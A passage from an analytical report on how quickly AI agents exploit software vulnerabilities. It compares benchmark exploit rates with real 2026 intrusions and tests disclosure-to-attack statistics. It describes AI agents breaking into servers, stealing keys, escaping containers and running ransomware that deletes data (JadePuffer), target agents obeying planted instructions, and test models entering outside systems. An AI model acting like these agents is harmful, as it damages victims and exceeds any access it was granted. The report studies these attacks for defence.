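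Some of the flaws may also be impossible to exploit, which would lower the rate for any agent. GPT-6 Astra later exploited 42.4% of all the flaws, or about 380, so at least that many are exploitable. The 157 that Mythos Preview exploited are therefore at most 41% of the exploitable flaws. Astra's result also means that at least about 140 of the flaws that no model exploited in the spring of 2026 are exploitable.

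The same comparison shows that these rates go out of date quickly. Within months, GPT-6 Astra, running without a time limit, more than doubled the best ExploitGym result. CVE-Genie's 51% comes from even older models.

### Ten attempts at the same flaw

An attacker whose agent fails can try again. Suppose an agent has a 14% chance of exploiting any flaw on each attempt, which is close to GPT-5.5's rate in ExploitGym. The chance of it failing ten times in a row is 0.86 to the tenth power, or about 22%, so with ten attempts at every flaw it would exploit about 78% of them.

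This calculation assumes that all flaws are equally hard to exploit. Suppose instead that, out of every ten flaws, the agent always exploits one, exploits a second 40% of the time, and never exploits the other eight. Its average success rate per attempt is still 14%, but after ten attempts at each flaw it will have exploited only about 20% of them, because the extra attempts almost guarantee success on the second flaw but don't help with the other eight. For the same average, any difference in difficulty between flaws makes the result lower than 78%.

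Real flaws seem to be much closer to the second case. Of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120, and 91 of these were the same. If all the flaws were equally hard, the overlap would be about 21 (157 × 120 ÷ 898). All the other models together solved 61, and Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 also solved all but four of those. Repeated attempts by a single model would probably overlap even more.

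In the experiment with Linux patches, giving GPT-5.1 Codex Max three attempts at each flaw instead of one raised its total from 56 flaws in 100 to 64. If all the flaws had been equally hard, the total should have been about 91.

Retrying helps when an agent fails by accident. Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-Genie repeatedly on 60 flaws, and the number of successes kept growing until about the seventh run. Most of the variation between runs came from installation. In one case, an agent had altered a system setting it needed later, and starting over solved the problem. When the flaw is unexploitable or the model lacks a skill the exploit requires, each new attempt is likely to fail in much the same way.

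Switching to another model can solve more flaws than rerunning the same one. GPT-5.5 solved 29 ExploitGym flaws that Mythos Preview had missed, and all seven models together solved 190 in two-hour runs. Six-hour runs by Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the total to 239. Mythos Preview must have solved nearly all of the 49 additional flaws, since Opus 4.6 solved only about 15 in six hours. Some of the additional solves may be due to the second attempt rather than the longer time limit. In total, nine runs per flaw, some by much weaker models, solved 27% of the benchmark.

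### Different answers for different flaws

AI agents can plausibly exploit most simple web flaws within hours. CVE-Genie, using older models, reproduced 11 of 21 database injections, 65 of 142 flaws that let an attacker plant a script in a web page, and 16 of 37 path traversals, all within three 45-minute runs. A newer system solved nearly all of CVE-Bench within eight hours per flaw, although its model's training data may have included information about those flaws. On more recent web flaws, the Ulysses agents exploited only 10 of 25 when given the advisory's facts. Because the sample is so small, the true rate for similar flaws could be from 21% to 61%, so this test doesn't establish whether agents can exploit most of them.

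For memory corruption without mitigations, the best published result is GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym, assuming OpenAI used the benchmark's main setting. Most of those successes probably took less than six hours. The model exploited fewer than half of the flaws, even with a triggering input supplied. If more than about 15% of the benchmark's flaws are unexploitable, however, it exploited more than half of those that can be exploited.

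The share is lower for hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra achieved code execution in 39% of its attempts on V8 bugs from summer 2026, and Mythos Preview gained full control through 38% of the Windows flaws. Both figures come from selected, serious bugs, and the first covers only the browser's JavaScript engine. The open-weight model's attacks on the whole Firefox browser took at least 12 hours.

However, an attacker rarely needs to exploit most flaws. The 21 Windows flaws came from just two months of patches, and someone with a limited account on an unpatched machine needed only one working exploit. With Mythos Preview, that person would have had eight, each within six hours of starting work on the flaw.

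## How fast AI-driven attacks on real systems have been

Unlike researchers running a laboratory test, people who investigate real attacks usually don't know when an agent started or what it was given. They time an attack from events they can date, such as the publication of a flaw or the attacker's first connection, and they have to infer whether an AI took part.

In spring 2026, attackers exploited two newly disclosed flaws, one within 10 hours of disclosure and the other within 20, but no evidence links those first attacks to AI. In other attacks, AI probably did much of the work and moved through the victims' systems in minutes. Those attackers got in through flaws that had been public for at least a month or with keys left exposed.

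### Two first attacks within a day of disclosure

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI applications. On 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC, an advisory on GitHub disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) puts the first attack at 16:04 the next day, 20 hours later. The first theft of data came about 25 hours after the advisory.

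Within hours of the advisory, Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up decoy servers (honeypots) and recorded the attacks on them. The measured time therefore ends at the first attack on a decoy, and attacks on real servers may have started earlier.

The first attempts came from four internet addresses that all sent the same code, probably on behalf of one attacker. The requests carried the name of Nuclei, a common scanning tool that uses a short template to test for each flaw. Nuclei's official collection had no template for this flaw and no public exploit existed, so someone had apparently written a template privately. Other attackers followed with their own scripts. Sysdig offers no evidence that AI was involved. A language model could have written the template, but the traffic would look the same whether or not it had.

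The second case was faster. Marimo is a notebook program that data scientists use to write and run Python code. It offered a command line through the browser without checking who was connecting. The advisory came out at 21:50 UTC on 8 April, and Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) dates the first attack to 07:31 the next morning, 9 hours and 41 minutes later. The flaw had no CVE number at that point, so counting from the CVE record would have given a negative time.

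The attacker took a file of passwords and keys 13 minutes after first connecting. Sysdig's figure of "under 3 minutes" for this theft covers only one of the attacker's several visits.

Sysdig draws two conclusions about the role of AI that are hard to reconcile. The attacker ran a short prepared script to confirm that the flaw worked, then explored the server by typing commands, mistyping some and taking breaks. Sysdig judges this exploration to be manual and "not AI-driven". But it also takes the speed of the attack to imply that attackers use AI to read advisories and build exploits. The speed is weak evidence for this, because a person could have written the exploit in minutes. By Sysdig's own account, the exploit consisted of opening one connection, and the advisory specified where to connect.

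AI could not have saved much exploit-writing time in either case. Even if the attacker spent an hour writing the Marimo exploit, a ten-minute pipeline like Weiss and Khayet's would have saved only 50 minutes of the 9 hours and 41 minutes.

### Telling an agent from a script

Investigators look for attackers who respond to an unexpected error with a specific correction within seconds, because the most likely explanation is a language model. A script can send hundreds of requests a second, but it can only handle the failures its author foresaw. A person can deal with unexpected errors but needs time to read them and type a reply.

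The code itself can also suggest that a language model wrote it. Models tend to write explanatory comments even in code that will run only once, and they sometimes invent details, such as a web address that does not exist. These signs do not show whether a person or an autonomous agent ran the code, because someone who pastes a chatbot's script into a terminal leaves the same comments.

A decoy system, or honeypot, can also test directly whether a visitor is a language model, by displaying text that a scanner would ignore but a model might obey. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built a honeypot that did this and measured how quickly each visitor replied.

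The best evidence of how much an AI did in an attack is a record of its sessions, which normally only the attacker and the model's provider have. Even this record does not always settle the question. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign. Outside experts questioned how autonomous the operation had been, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

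Of these methods, only session records can reveal AI that the attacker used solely to prepare. If an agent writes an exploit and an ordinary scanner delivers it, the honeypot records an ordinary scan. Investigators can therefore find signs of AI in an attack but can seldom rule out its use, including in the first attacks on Langflow and Marimo.

### Exposed keys and a cloud takeover in minutes

The clearest timed case of an attack on a misconfiguration dates from 28 November 2025. Brucato and Clark (2026) describe it in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. The attacker found access keys in storage that an Amazon cloud customer had left open to the public. The keys belonged to a user who had limited rights but could change the code of a small program that ran with administrator rights. The attacker changed the program to issue new keys for an administrator.

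The eight minutes are counted from when the attacker extracted the keys, so they exclude the earlier search for open storage. In the detailed timeline, the attacker replaced the program's code at eight minutes and created a new administrator account at 11, so gaining full control took between eight and 11 minutes. The whole attack lasted 1 hour and 51 minutes, until the attacker lost access. By then the attacker had used 19 identities in the victim's cloud, run AI models on the victim's account and briefly rented an expensive machine.

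Brucato and Clark, both of Sysdig, infer from several traces that the attacker used AI. The attacker produced well-commented code with thorough error handling very quickly. One script tried to download files from a repository that does not exist. The attacker also tried to enter cloud accounts outside the victim's organisation, including one numbered 123456789012, and named one session "claude-session". The missing repository is the most persuasive evidence, because models often invent such names. The account number is weaker evidence, because people also use it as a placeholder in documentation.

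Given these traces, a model probably wrote much of the code. The traces do not show whether the model also decided what to do next, and Brucato and Clark call the attack "AI-assisted" rather than autonomous.

Eight minutes may not be unusually fast. ITPro's *Cyber attacks in the cloud take less than ten minutes to launch* reports earlier Sysdig figures in which attackers took ten minutes to go from finding a working credential to launching an attack, and were idle for five of those minutes. Sysdig attributed the speed to automation. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because launching an attack is a looser endpoint than gaining administrator rights, but the older one shows that attackers were already moving through cloud systems in minutes.

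### From a Marimo server to an internal database

On 10 May 2026, a month after the Marimo advisory, an attacker used the same flaw in a longer intrusion. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) calls it the first agent-driven intrusion Sysdig's researchers had captured. The attacker entered a Marimo server, collected cloud keys from it and used them to fetch a login key from the victim's cloud account. The attacker then used the login key to enter a second server and copy an internal database from it.

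The timestamps in Clark's report run from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, which is 69 minutes, although Clark says the whole chain took "under one hour" and Alger (2026) repeats that figure in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*. Nothing visible happened for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the Marimo session and the first use of the stolen cloud keys, leaving about 21 minutes of visible activity. The attacker took just under six minutes from the first use of the cloud keys to the last copy of the database, and spent the final 113 seconds on the second server.

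Clark attributes everything after the break-in to an agent, but his detailed evidence comes from those 113 seconds. One block of commands began with a Chinese comment meaning "see what else we can do". Prepared scripts rarely contain such remarks. A person might type one, but this attacker sent commands from six internet addresses in quick succession. Clark calls the pace "sub-second", although eight blocks in 113 seconds is about one every 15 seconds. A person could paste prepared commands at that rate but would struggle to read each result and write the next block.

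The commands also looked as if a program would read their output. They printed separators between results, cut long listings short and suppressed error messages. Some used a password that an earlier command had just found. Clark concedes that a good script could do any one of these things, and he bases his argument on their combination.

Clark's weakest argument is that a model must have guessed the names of the database tables because nothing on the server identified the application. The attacker copied tables with names typical of Langflow, plus one that Langflow does not have. But the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before copying the first one, and Clark does not report what the list contained, so the attacker may have read the names there. An agent could have done that too, so this objection weakens the argument about guessing more than the conclusion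 that a model was involved.

A model, then, probably wrote the commands in the final stage. Much less is known about what the human did. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the stolen keys from one set of tools to another before using them in the cloud, and a person may have done that by hand. He does not say whether the servers belonged to a real company or were decoys. This matters for speed because a decoy has no defenders trying to stop the attack.

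### JadePuffer's repairs

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July 2026, describes what Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation run end to end by a language model. Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's data and demand payment for the key. Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer, and CyberScoop dates the attack to late June.

JadePuffer broke in through an older Langflow flaw, which had been in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities since May 2025. The agent searched the Langflow server for passwords and keys, then attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration entries there, deleted the originals and other databases, and left a ransom note. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying.

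Clark gives timings for individual steps but no total duration. The most precise timing is for the agent's repair of an administrator account it had created with a faulty password. Its login failed at 19:34:36. Within 31 seconds it had sent a correction that deleted the account and recreated it by a different method, and 11 seconds later the login worked. The agent's search for ways to break out of the database's container took about eight minutes. Clark also counts more than 600 distinct pieces of attack code in a "compressed window", but doesn't say how long that was.

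The quick repair is good evidence that an AI model was involved, because it addressed the likely cause of the failure rather than simply repeating the attempt. The code was also full of remarks explaining why each step was worthwhile. Clark adds that the agent acted on text planted on the target, which would be even stronger evidence, but he does not disclose the text or what the agent did in response.

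According to Forkast, people set up the infrastructure, chose the victim and obtained the first credentials, steps that "end to end" leaves out. The agent logged in to the database server with an administrator password, whose source Clark does not know. If a person supplied it, the agent never had to break into its main target. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (2026) therefore overstates the agent's autonomy in its headline, and HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* is more accurate. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks a human was directing the model. He considers that person unskilled because the attacker kept no decryption keys (Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*).

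JadePuffer returned to the same Langflow server in July. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the agent tried and failed to download a ready-made ransomware program. It then began writing a script to break out of Langflow's container and run the program on the host machine. The timeline lists seven versions of the script, most of which corrected a fault in the previous one. The last came 5 minutes and 27 seconds after the first.

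Of these cases, this one comes closest to providing a development time measured in a real attack. However, the time was measured from the first version of the script, not from when the agent received its task. The script also relied on an unsafe setting that let programs inside the container control the software that runs containers, so the agent did not have to exploit another bug.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Reading | Likely role of AI |
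|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, March 2026 | advisory published | first attack on a decoy | 20 hours | no evidence of any |
| Marimo, April 2026 | advisory published | first attack on a decoy | 9 hours 41 minutes | no evidence of any; exploration looked manual |
| Cloud takeover, November 2025 | attacker extracts exposed keys | administrator access | 8 to 11 minutes | wrote code, perhaps more |
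| Marimo, May 2026 | first connection | last copy of the database | 69 minutes, 48 of them idle | composed commands, most clearly in the last 113 seconds |
| JadePuffer, June 2026 | failed login | successful login | 42 seconds | found and fixed the fault |
| JadePuffer, July 2026 | first version of a script | final version | 5 minutes 27 seconds | wrote and revised the script |

No case in the table gives the total time for a whole AI-driven attack, from the disclosure of a new flaw through the writing of the exploit to the theft of data. All six accounts also come from Sysdig, which sells software for detecting attacks like these.

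### An agent that chose targets quickly and got nowhere

The most direct evidence of an attacker's agent at work comes from session logs that the agent exposed by mistake. In spring 2026, an attacker in China was controlling the agent through the messaging app Telegram. When asked to start a file server, the agent started it in the attacker's home directory, which exposed everything there to the internet, including the logs. Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered them and so did not have to guess the AI's role from the attack's style or speed.

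The agent ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, inside an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. In a session on 7 May, it tried to exploit the Langflow flaw disclosed in March. It downloaded a public exploit rather than writing one. It found 84 Langflow servers through a search engine for internet-connected systems, and a scan found one running a vulnerable version. The exploit works only if the server logs visitors in automatically or the attacker knows the identifier of a public workflow. Neither was true of this server, so the attempt failed.

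The agent then looked for a better opportunity without further instructions, as far as the logs show. It counted exposed servers across ten families of software, searched GitHub for popular exploits and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. The search engine listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them and probed about 40, three of which ran vulnerable versions. The n8n exploit also needs an upload form that works without a login, but every form the agent found required one. The recovered log ends after a scan of more than 50 other systems found no open forms.

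AXE's agents had also failed in the laboratory when logins or settings were missing, but they often did not detect the problem. DeepSeek detected it and moved on. A more capable model would have done no better with the same exploits on the same servers, though it might have found another way in.

Unit 42 writes that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", but publishes no step-by-step timings. The comparison seems exaggerated, because a person with an ordinary scanning script can also check 40 servers in minutes. The agent probably saved more time by deciding what to attack next, since a person would have had to read advisories and exploit code to do this.

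The same attacker did better without the agent. The attacker used custom scanners and conventional methods to steal data from three organisations through a Citrix flaw and to run commands on 11 Marimo servers through the flaw disclosed in April. Unit 42 classes these attacks as manual, but AI may have helped prepare them. The attacker had given OpenAI's coding agent Codex access to the folders used for developing exploits, and no record of those sessions survived. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believes was the attacker's.

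The attacker also maintained a service that gathered new disclosures from 17 sources, used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sent alerts over Telegram. Such a service could shorten the time from disclosure to attack even if a person wrote every exploit, because the attacker would start sooner. Unit 42 does not report how much time it saved.

### How often agents attack

Among these sources, only Palisade Research's honeypot gives even a rough rate. By January 2025 it had recorded 8.1 million attack attempts and eight possible AI agents, or about one in a million. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because agents have become much more capable since. It also excludes any agent that ignored the planted text, and one honeypot does not represent the whole internet.

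No equally direct evidence seems to exist for 2026. Clark described the May intrusion as the first of its kind, which suggests that agents were still rare then, even among the attacks seen by a company that runs many decoys. But Sysdig does not say how many intrusions it examined, so its cases do not give a rate either. After the JadePuffer report, the security company ZeroFox said it had not yet seen ready-made kits for agent-run attacks on sale, and it judged the code that autonomous agents produce to be unreliable.

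Other honeypot figures are easy to misread because they count attacks on AI systems rather than by them. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reports 91,403 attack sessions against fake AI servers between October 2025 and January 2026, but the figure doesn't show how many of the attackers were agents.

*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, covers similar decoys. Wiz found that attackers had adapted their tools to the inner workings of each program. This takes specialised knowledge, but a person can get it by reading the source code. Wiz does not attribute the attacks to AI or say how many there were. In some of them, the target's own AI agent carried out the attacker's commands, apparently because the attacker had tricked it with planted instructions.

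Some of the agents that break into real systems are run by security testers rather than attackers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how its models entered outside companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A company that noticed such an intrusion could easily have mistaken it for a criminal attack.

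## Whether attacks now follow disclosure sooner

Attackers reached the Langflow and Marimo decoys within a day of disclosure, but some attackers moved that fast before AI agents existed. Of the known flaws from 2023 that attackers later used, 12% were exploited within a day, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Judging whether attacks in general now come sooner requires dates for hundreds of flaws, and the organisations that have collected them disagree. Mandiant's average time to exploitation has fallen from two months to less than zero, but Lbath and colleagues find that newly disclosed flaws reach CISA's exploited-vulnerability catalogue no sooner than they did in 2022.

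### An average below zero

Google's Mandiant averages the number of days from a flaw's patch to its first known attack, counting days before the patch as negative. The table's first two figures come from Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*, the next two from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

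| Period | Mean days from patch to first attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

The mean fell by 70 days in total, 58 of them by 2023. As Lbath and colleagues point out, language models were not yet finding vulnerabilities in real software then, so most of the fall must have other causes. Mandiant does not attribute the rest to AI either. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that the firm does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

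Attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, as Kutscher concludes from the mean of −7 days, but a negative mean alone doesn't show this. If attackers exploit one flaw 90 days before its patch and four others 15 days after theirs, the mean is −6 days, even though four of the five attacks came after the patch. In 2023, attackers exploited 97 of Mandiant's 138 flaws (70%) as zero-days, yet the mean was positive because they exploited some of the other 41 long after the patch.

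Earlier attacks on zero-days can also lower the mean on their own. With the 2023 mix of flaws, the mean would have dropped from 5 days to −7 if attacks on the zero-days had begun 17 days earlier on average (12 × 138 ÷ 97), with no change in how quickly attackers exploited known flaws. For known flaws to cause the same drop, attackers would have had to exploit them 40 days sooner on average, and they were already exploiting more than half within a month.

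An agent could produce a negative interval by finding zero-days, but not by building exploits from patches, because it would need the patch first. Attackers do not seem to be using more zero-days, however. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google, counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and see the number stabilising. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) nevertheless infers from the falling mean interval that zero-day exploitation is accelerating.

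The mean also includes only the first attack on each flaw. The three flaws exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days. One was in Microsoft's SharePoint server, and at least two groups exploited it before the patch and three more afterwards. How quickly those three acted has no effect on the mean.

Mandiant's figures for known flaws alone show little change in how quickly attacks came within the first month. In the firm's 2020 analysis, by Metrick and colleagues, attackers exploited about 29% of the flaws within a week of the patch and 64% within a month. In 2023 the shares were 29% and 56%. Late attacks had become rarer by 2023. In earlier years, at least a quarter of the flaws went more than six months without an attack, compared with only two of the 41 in 2023.

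Mandiant did its analysis in 2024, so some of those late attacks may not have happened yet. For example, the analysis could not have included a 2023 flaw that attackers first used in 2026. CPO Magazine suggests that better detection also explains part of the fall, although Mandiant says it has specific data showing that attackers deliberately move faster to beat patching cycles.

Mandiant also reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. This interval starts once the victim is compromised, so it does not measure how soon attacks follow disclosure.

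### Five years of CISA listings

Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record. The median time from record to listing showed no trend from 2022 to 2026, staying between 2 and 5 days every year. The share of each year's flaws that CISA listed on or before the day of the record also showed no trend, staying between 24% and 30%.

Rapid7 (2026) also measured the median time from publication to CISA's listing, which fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. The 2025 median is within Lbath and colleagues' range, so the two sources disagree about 2024. Rapid7 does not mention a 90-day limit, and including listings after 90 days would raise its medians. Two years of data are also too few to distinguish a trend from ordinary variation.

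Rapid7 found a larger change in the number of flaws under attack. Confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed flaws rated high or critical rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. But the rise did not continue. Rapid7's *Quarterly Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counts 40 such flaws in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 45 a year earlier, although disclosures had doubled. (Rapid7 calls this a 21% fall, but its counts give 11%.)

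A stable median is limited evidence against acceleration, because attacks on the slower half of the flaws can speed up without changing it. Attackers already exploited the typical flaw in Lbath and colleagues' sample so quickly that an agent could have saved them only a few days. Agents should help most with flaws that used to take weeks to exploit, which are in the slower half. If CISA listed five flaws after 0, 1, 3, 30 and 80 days one year and after 0, 1, 3, 6 and 7 days the next, the median would be three days in both years.

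The 90-day limit could even make faster attacks look slower. If agents let attackers exploit a flaw after 60 days that would otherwise have taken them 200, the flaw enters the sample with a long delay and pushes the median up. To detect such a change, researchers would have to track the slower part of the distribution or count how many flaws are attacked within a fixed time.

Public exploit code appeared later in 2026, a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days in 2020 to 2025, possibly because people could not keep up with the growing number of new records. Rapid7 counted 270 new high or critical flaws with a public proof of concept in the second quarter of 2026, up from 153 a year earlier, but their share of all new high or critical flaws fell from 3.6% to 3.2%.

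The release of public exploit code is a poor guide to when attacks start. Mandiant found no consistent relationship between the two in 2023, and 72% of the flaws with public exploit code had no known attacks. Public code may become an even worse guide, because an attacker whose agent can write an exploit doesn't need to wait for a public one and has no reason to publish it.

### Opposite trends in VulnCheck's catalogue

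VulnCheck's catalogue is much larger than CISA's. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that 23.43% of the 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 were attacked on or before the day of the CVE record, down from 28.93% in 2025. That suggests attacks are slower, but the median time from the CVE record to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests they are faster.

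The full distribution explains most of this. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a longer edition of Garrity's analysis, gives counts for the 495 flaws beside a second, unlabelled set of counts that totals 884. The second set appears to cover all of 2025, because 29.0% of its flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published.

| Time from CVE record to first evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
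|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

The first two rows together make up 38% of the flaws in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so attacks within a month of publication were about equally common in both years. The median fell because flaws more than a year old dropped from 36% of the catalogue's additions in 2025 to 30% in 2026. That shift lowers the median even if attackers exploit new flaws no faster.

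The one sign of acceleration in these counts is that, in half a year, attackers first used 75 flaws between 1 and 31 days after publication, almost as many as the 80 in all of 2025. Excluding flaws attacked on or before publication day, the share attacked within the first month rose from 13% to 20%, which is too large a change to attribute to chance. This could mean that attackers are getting faster at exploiting known flaws, or that CVE records now appear sooner, so that some attacks that would once have preceded the record now follow it. VulnCheck itself published the CVE records for 34 of the 495 flaws and says it tries to publish such information as early as possible.

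Garrity also grouped flaws by when their CVE records were published. Roughly 200 of those published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. This is better evidence against a general acceleration than the CISA median, because the count should have risen if agents were turning slow attacks into fast ones. Meanwhile, the number of published CVEs grew by 45% over the previous six months.

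As a result, VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published CVEs fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023, even though the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. Most of the 495 newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a month, and some for more than four years, so the ratio is not the share of new CVEs that attackers exploit. The ratio implies about 35,000 new CVEs in the half-year, so the 200 or so flaws attacked within 31 days are about 0.6% of them. That share will grow as attackers exploit more of them later.

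### Different trends from the same attacks

The choice of statistic can easily reverse a trend, as an invented example of twelve flaws shows. Six were disclosed in year one, and their first attacks came 10 days before disclosure and 1, 4, 20, 45 and 300 days after. Six more were disclosed in year two, with first attacks 100 days before disclosure and 3, 8, 25, 50 and 300 days after. Both 300-day attacks happened in the calendar year after disclosure. The mean time from disclosure to first attack fell from 60 days to about 48, but the median rose from 12 days to 16.5. Apart from the zero-days, which were attacked before disclosure, no flaw from year two was attacked sooner than the flaw in the same position in year one's list.

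Suppose also that a catalogue listed the zero-days on the day of disclosure. It listed the other year-one flaws 30 days after the attack and the other year-two flaws 5 days after, because reporting had improved. Finally, suppose attackers used some old flaws for the first time. They used four in year one, between 900 and 2,500 days after disclosure, and one in year two, 900 days after disclosure.

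| Statistic, in days from disclosure | Year one | Year two | Attacks appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median to first attack, all attacks known | 12 | 16.5 | slower |
| Mean to first attack, all attacks known | 60 | 48 | faster |
| Median to first attack, counted at the end of year two | 12 | 8 | faster |
| Mean to first attack, counted at the end of year two | 60 | −3 | faster |
| Median to catalogue listing | 42 | 21.5 | faster |
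| Median to first attack, grouped by year of attack, with old flaws | 45 | 25 | faster |

Only the first row correctly shows that attackers did not speed up. The mean falls because attackers began using one zero-day earlier. At the end of year two, the attack that will come after 300 days has not happened yet, so attackers appear to have exploited all the newer flaws quickly. The time to listing halves because the catalogue improved. In the last row, the median falls because attackers revived fewer old flaws.

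Each of the real statistics has at least one of these weaknesses. Mandiant's mean mixes zero-days with known flaws, and its figure for 2025, published in March 2026, will change if attackers later exploit more of that year's flaws. VulnCheck's median of 80 days depends on how many old flaws come under attack. Lbath and colleagues avoid the problem of future attacks by including only records at least 104 days old, and their 90-day limit removes old flaws. But they measure the time to CISA's listing, not to the attack, so faster attacks would not show up if CISA took correspondingly longer to list the flaws.

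### Attacks since the summer of 2026

Because of the 104-day wait, the analysis stops with CVE records from mid-July 2026. VulnCheck's figures end in June. Neither can show what attackers have done with the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which came out at the end of August.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay published by the investment firm a16z, describes an attack that began on 31 August. A single operator used a few hundred agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack PaperCut, which manages printers in schools and offices. The agents set up a test lab, wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and obtained a list of targets from an internet scanning service. They broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company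 GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, about half of them schools.

This case comes closer than any of Sysdig's to a complete timed attack by agents on newly disclosed flaws. The first break-in came about four days after disclosure, which is within the range of medians that Lbath and colleagues report for years before such agents existed. The case stands out because one operator compromised 395 organisations, but a catalogue that records only the first attack on each flaw would not show this.

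In October, attackers exploited flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, before the flaws were disclosed. According to Ezra and Zhang, details of two critical flaws leaked before the patch, and attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers four days before disclosure and 12 hours before the fix. Lbath and colleagues say three parties had reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. If AI leads several people to find the same flaw independently more often, more attacks may come before disclosure even if nobody gets faster at turning patches into exploits.

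Ezra and Zhang quote Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, as writing that AI makes it easier to turn a patch or an advisory into a working exploit. That may be true, but the first PHP attempts came before there was a public fix to study.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) concludes from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. This goes further than Mandiant did in March. A faster pace of exploitation could mean that attackers exploit more flaws each month or exploit each one sooner, and only the second would shorten the time between disclosure and attack.

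### Why the records might not match the demonstrations

By spring 2026, agents could build exploits from patches within hours, but attack records up to the summer show little change. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have handled the extra vulnerabilities at the same pace as before, or that attackers may not yet use agents at scale or in ways the catalogues capture. They say the records are not enough to tell which explanation is right. It is also possible that writing the exploit rarely held attackers back.

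Slow adoption is the simplest explanation for the period up to July. Claude Mythos Preview was not publicly available, and Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to agents. If slow adoption is the main reason, the statistics should start to change with flaws disclosed after August, as more attackers use open-weight models like the one behind the PaperCut attack. Complete data for those flaws will not exist until early 2027. AI companies could provide more direct evidence by publishing how often they catch customers building exploits for new flaws, but nobody can collect such figures for models that attackers run themselves.

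The catalogues miss attacks. Using its own decoys, which are real vulnerable machines, VulnCheck recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue. CISA was the first to report exploitation of 19 of the 495. The catalogues' counts also depend on who is looking. Companies that specialise in the website software WordPress began registering many more flaws in its plug-ins from 2024, and Garrity links this to much of the growth in exploited flaws since then.

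A catalogue that always misses the same proportion of attacks could still show whether the attacks it records are coming sooner after disclosure. It would hide an acceleration only if it missed a growing share of the fast attacks, which could happen if flaws are disclosed faster than people can write detection rules for them. Decoys that record all traffic would help, because researchers could later search the recordings for attacks they did not recognise at the time.

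Attacks on many flaws are probably limited by another step, such as finding targets, or by a lack of interest. The number of flaws attacked within a month of disclosure has stayed close to 200 while the number of new flaws has grown rapidly, so attackers evidently don't use most of them. They also don't seem to prefer flaws that AI found. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery.

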